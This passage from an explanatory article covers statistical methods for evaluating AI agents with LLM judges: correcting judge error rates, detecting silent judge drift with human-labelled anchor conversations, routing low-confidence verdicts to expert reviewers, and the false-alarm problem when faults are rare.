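A new version of the agent can also change the judge's error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate in biology, but the judges were much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Their J was 0.09 or 0.18 for Gemma and 0.38 or 0.53 for Qwen.

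When Fiedler used one set of error rates to correct both models' scores, the corrected scores put Gemma behind by 33 points with one judge and 22 with the other, and neither interval included zero. The uncorrected scores were also wrong, but by less. Prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, by 13 to 15 points, but most of the intervals did not contain the true difference.

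Correction made the comparison worse because the formula divides by J. If J is 0.55, a 4-point error in the judge's expected pass rate becomes a 7-point error in the estimate. The shop should therefore label some conversations from each new version before comparing corrected scores. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each version, with intervals, and making weaker claims if J is low or differs between versions.

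*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that correcting the LLM judge's scores with a simple adjustment for each metric worked well for retail conversations, and that the ratio of human to judge scores was stable for most metrics. The judge's scores diverged most from human judgement on the two safety metrics, which still needed human review. The paper recommends setting the adjustment separately for each metric and domain.

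If only the judge changes, the shop can keep its human labels, run the new judge on the labelled conversations and measure the error rates again. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends doing this after any change to the judge's model, rubric or response format, because even an edit meant only to clarify the prompt can change how strict a judge is. It also recommends storing the judge's version with each label, although the stored version won't show a change if a supplier updates the model without renaming it.

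### Detecting a silent change in the judge

Rescoring old conversations reveals unannounced changes in the judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) automates this check with a fixed set of human-labelled conversations, called anchors. The current judge repeatedly rescores these anchors, and a monitor raises an alarm if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changes.

Li tested this on streams of 1,200 items, with 200 anchors and one rescored after every fifth item. Partway through, Li switched the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores on most measures. The monitor detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another, typically after about 500 more items, which is about six hours at 2,000 conversations a day. With 50 anchors and one rescored every 20 items, it detected only 7% of the changes.

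A lenient judge raises the scores, so it can't cause a false alarm about the agent. A stricter prompt was the harder test because it lowered the scores and made the agent look worse. After an alarm about the agent, Li's system waited up to 300 items for the anchors to trigger one too. On the first dataset, it correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs.

Li describes the usual way to test for a change as comparing recent scores with a baseline after every new result, at the 5% significance level. A single test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one false alarm grows as the test is repeated. On Li's first dataset, this method raised a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed.

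Li's alternative keeps a running measure of the evidence that the judge has changed. The measure rises when new data support a change and falls when they don't, and the method raises an alarm only when the measure is large. This limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the team checks. Li set the limit at 10%, and the false alarm rate in the tests was 3%.

Anchors can't detect the kind of drift that *PromptOps* describes, because they don't change when the traffic does. If customers start making requests that the judge handles badly, its scores on the old conversations stay the same. The shop therefore needs to keep labeling random samples of new conversations, in addition to keeping a fixed set of old labels.

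### Sending uncertain cases to people

Reviewers can use their labels to correct the judge's individual verdicts as well as to measure the overall pass rate. They make better use of their time if they concentrate on conversations where the judge's confidence is low. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed do this, including one whose agent helps clinicians get insurance approval. Their judges give each response a confidence score. Experts review the low-confidence cases, along with a random share of the high-confidence ones.

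The random share is needed to estimate the failure rate. Suppose the shop's judge confidently passes 1,900 of a day's 2,000 conversations and is unsure about the other 100. Experts read all 100 uncertain conversations and find 30 bad. They also audit a random 100 of the 1,900 that passed and find 3 bad.

| Group | Conversations | Reviewed | Bad among those reviewed | Estimated bad in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
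| Judge unsure | 100 | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Judge confident | 1,900 | 100 | 3 | 57 |
| All | 2,000 | 200 | 33 | 87 |

The estimated failure rate is 87 / 2,000, or 4.4%. Dividing the 33 bad conversations by the 200 reviewed would give 16.5%, which is too high because uncertain cases are overrepresented in the reviewed set. Assuming that the confident verdicts were all correct would give only 1.5%. The judge's confident mistakes probably outnumber the bad conversations in the uncertain group, and the shop would not know about them without the audit.

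The estimate is still imprecise. Three bad conversations out of 100 are compatible with a true share of about 1% to 8%, or roughly 20 to 160 bad conversations among the 1,900. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the audit, so the best way for the shop to improve the estimate is to audit more of the confident cases.

Some teams instead have people review the cases where two automated graders disagree. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that this misses mistakes the graders share. If the judge and a second model both miss a skipped identity check, their scores agree and nobody reviews the conversation.

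Routing also depends on how well the judge's confidence scores match its accuracy. If a judge reports 95% confidence in verdicts that are right only 80% of the time, too few cases will reach an expert. The shop can check this in its audits by comparing the judge's confidence with how often people agree with its verdicts. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) proposes a more formal method for estimating confidence that supports guarantees about agreement with people. The paper still advises care in high-stakes settings because biases may remain.

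### Why rare faults swamp the reviewers

A judge that seems accurate can produce mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose, as before, that one conversation in 500 contains a serious fault. The judge catches 80% of these faults and wrongly flags 5% of the other conversations. In a day's 2,000 conversations:

- 4 contain the fault, and the judge flags 3.2 of them on average.
- 1,996 don't, and the judge flags about 100 of them.

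Only 3.2 of about 103 flags are correct, or 3%. At six minutes per flag, reviewers would spend about ten hours a day to find three faults. That is still much better than reading conversations at random, since they would have to read about 1,600 to find as many. But reviewers who see 97 false alarms in every 100 flags may start dismissing flags without reading closely.

Catching more faults would barely change this. Even if the judge caught all four, only 4% of its flags would be correct. Reducing false alarms from 5% to 0.5% would raise the figure to 24%. The shop could run a second check on every flagged conversation before a person reviews it, ideally with a program that compares the refund with the account records. A second LLM judge would help less if it tended to raise the same false alarms as the first.

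The reviewers' labels on these flags can't show how common the fault is. The share of correct flags, 3%, is about 15 times the true fault rate of 0.2%. Dividing the three confirmed faults by all 2,000 conversations gives 0.15%, which counts only the faults the judge caught. If the judge catches 80% of faults, there were about four that day. If it catches 10%, there were about 30. The reviewers would confirm the same three faults either way, because they never opened the conversations containing the missed ones.

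The correction formula can't make the estimate reliable either. If the fault became twice as common, the share of conversations flagged would rise only from 5.15% to 5.30%. The shop would need to know the judge's false alarm rate very precisely to interpret such a small change, but with 100 labelled good conversations it could estimate that rate only to within about 4 percentage points.

Random audits of unflagged conversations would find missed faults slowly. On average, fewer than one of the day's 1,897 unflagged conversations contains the fault, so auditing 100 a day would find one about every 24 days. Audits are more useful for setting an upper limit on the fault rate. If reviewers read 3,000 random unflagged conversations and find no faults, the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 contains one. The shop can estimate what share of faults the judge catches by testing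 it on deliberately damaged conversations.
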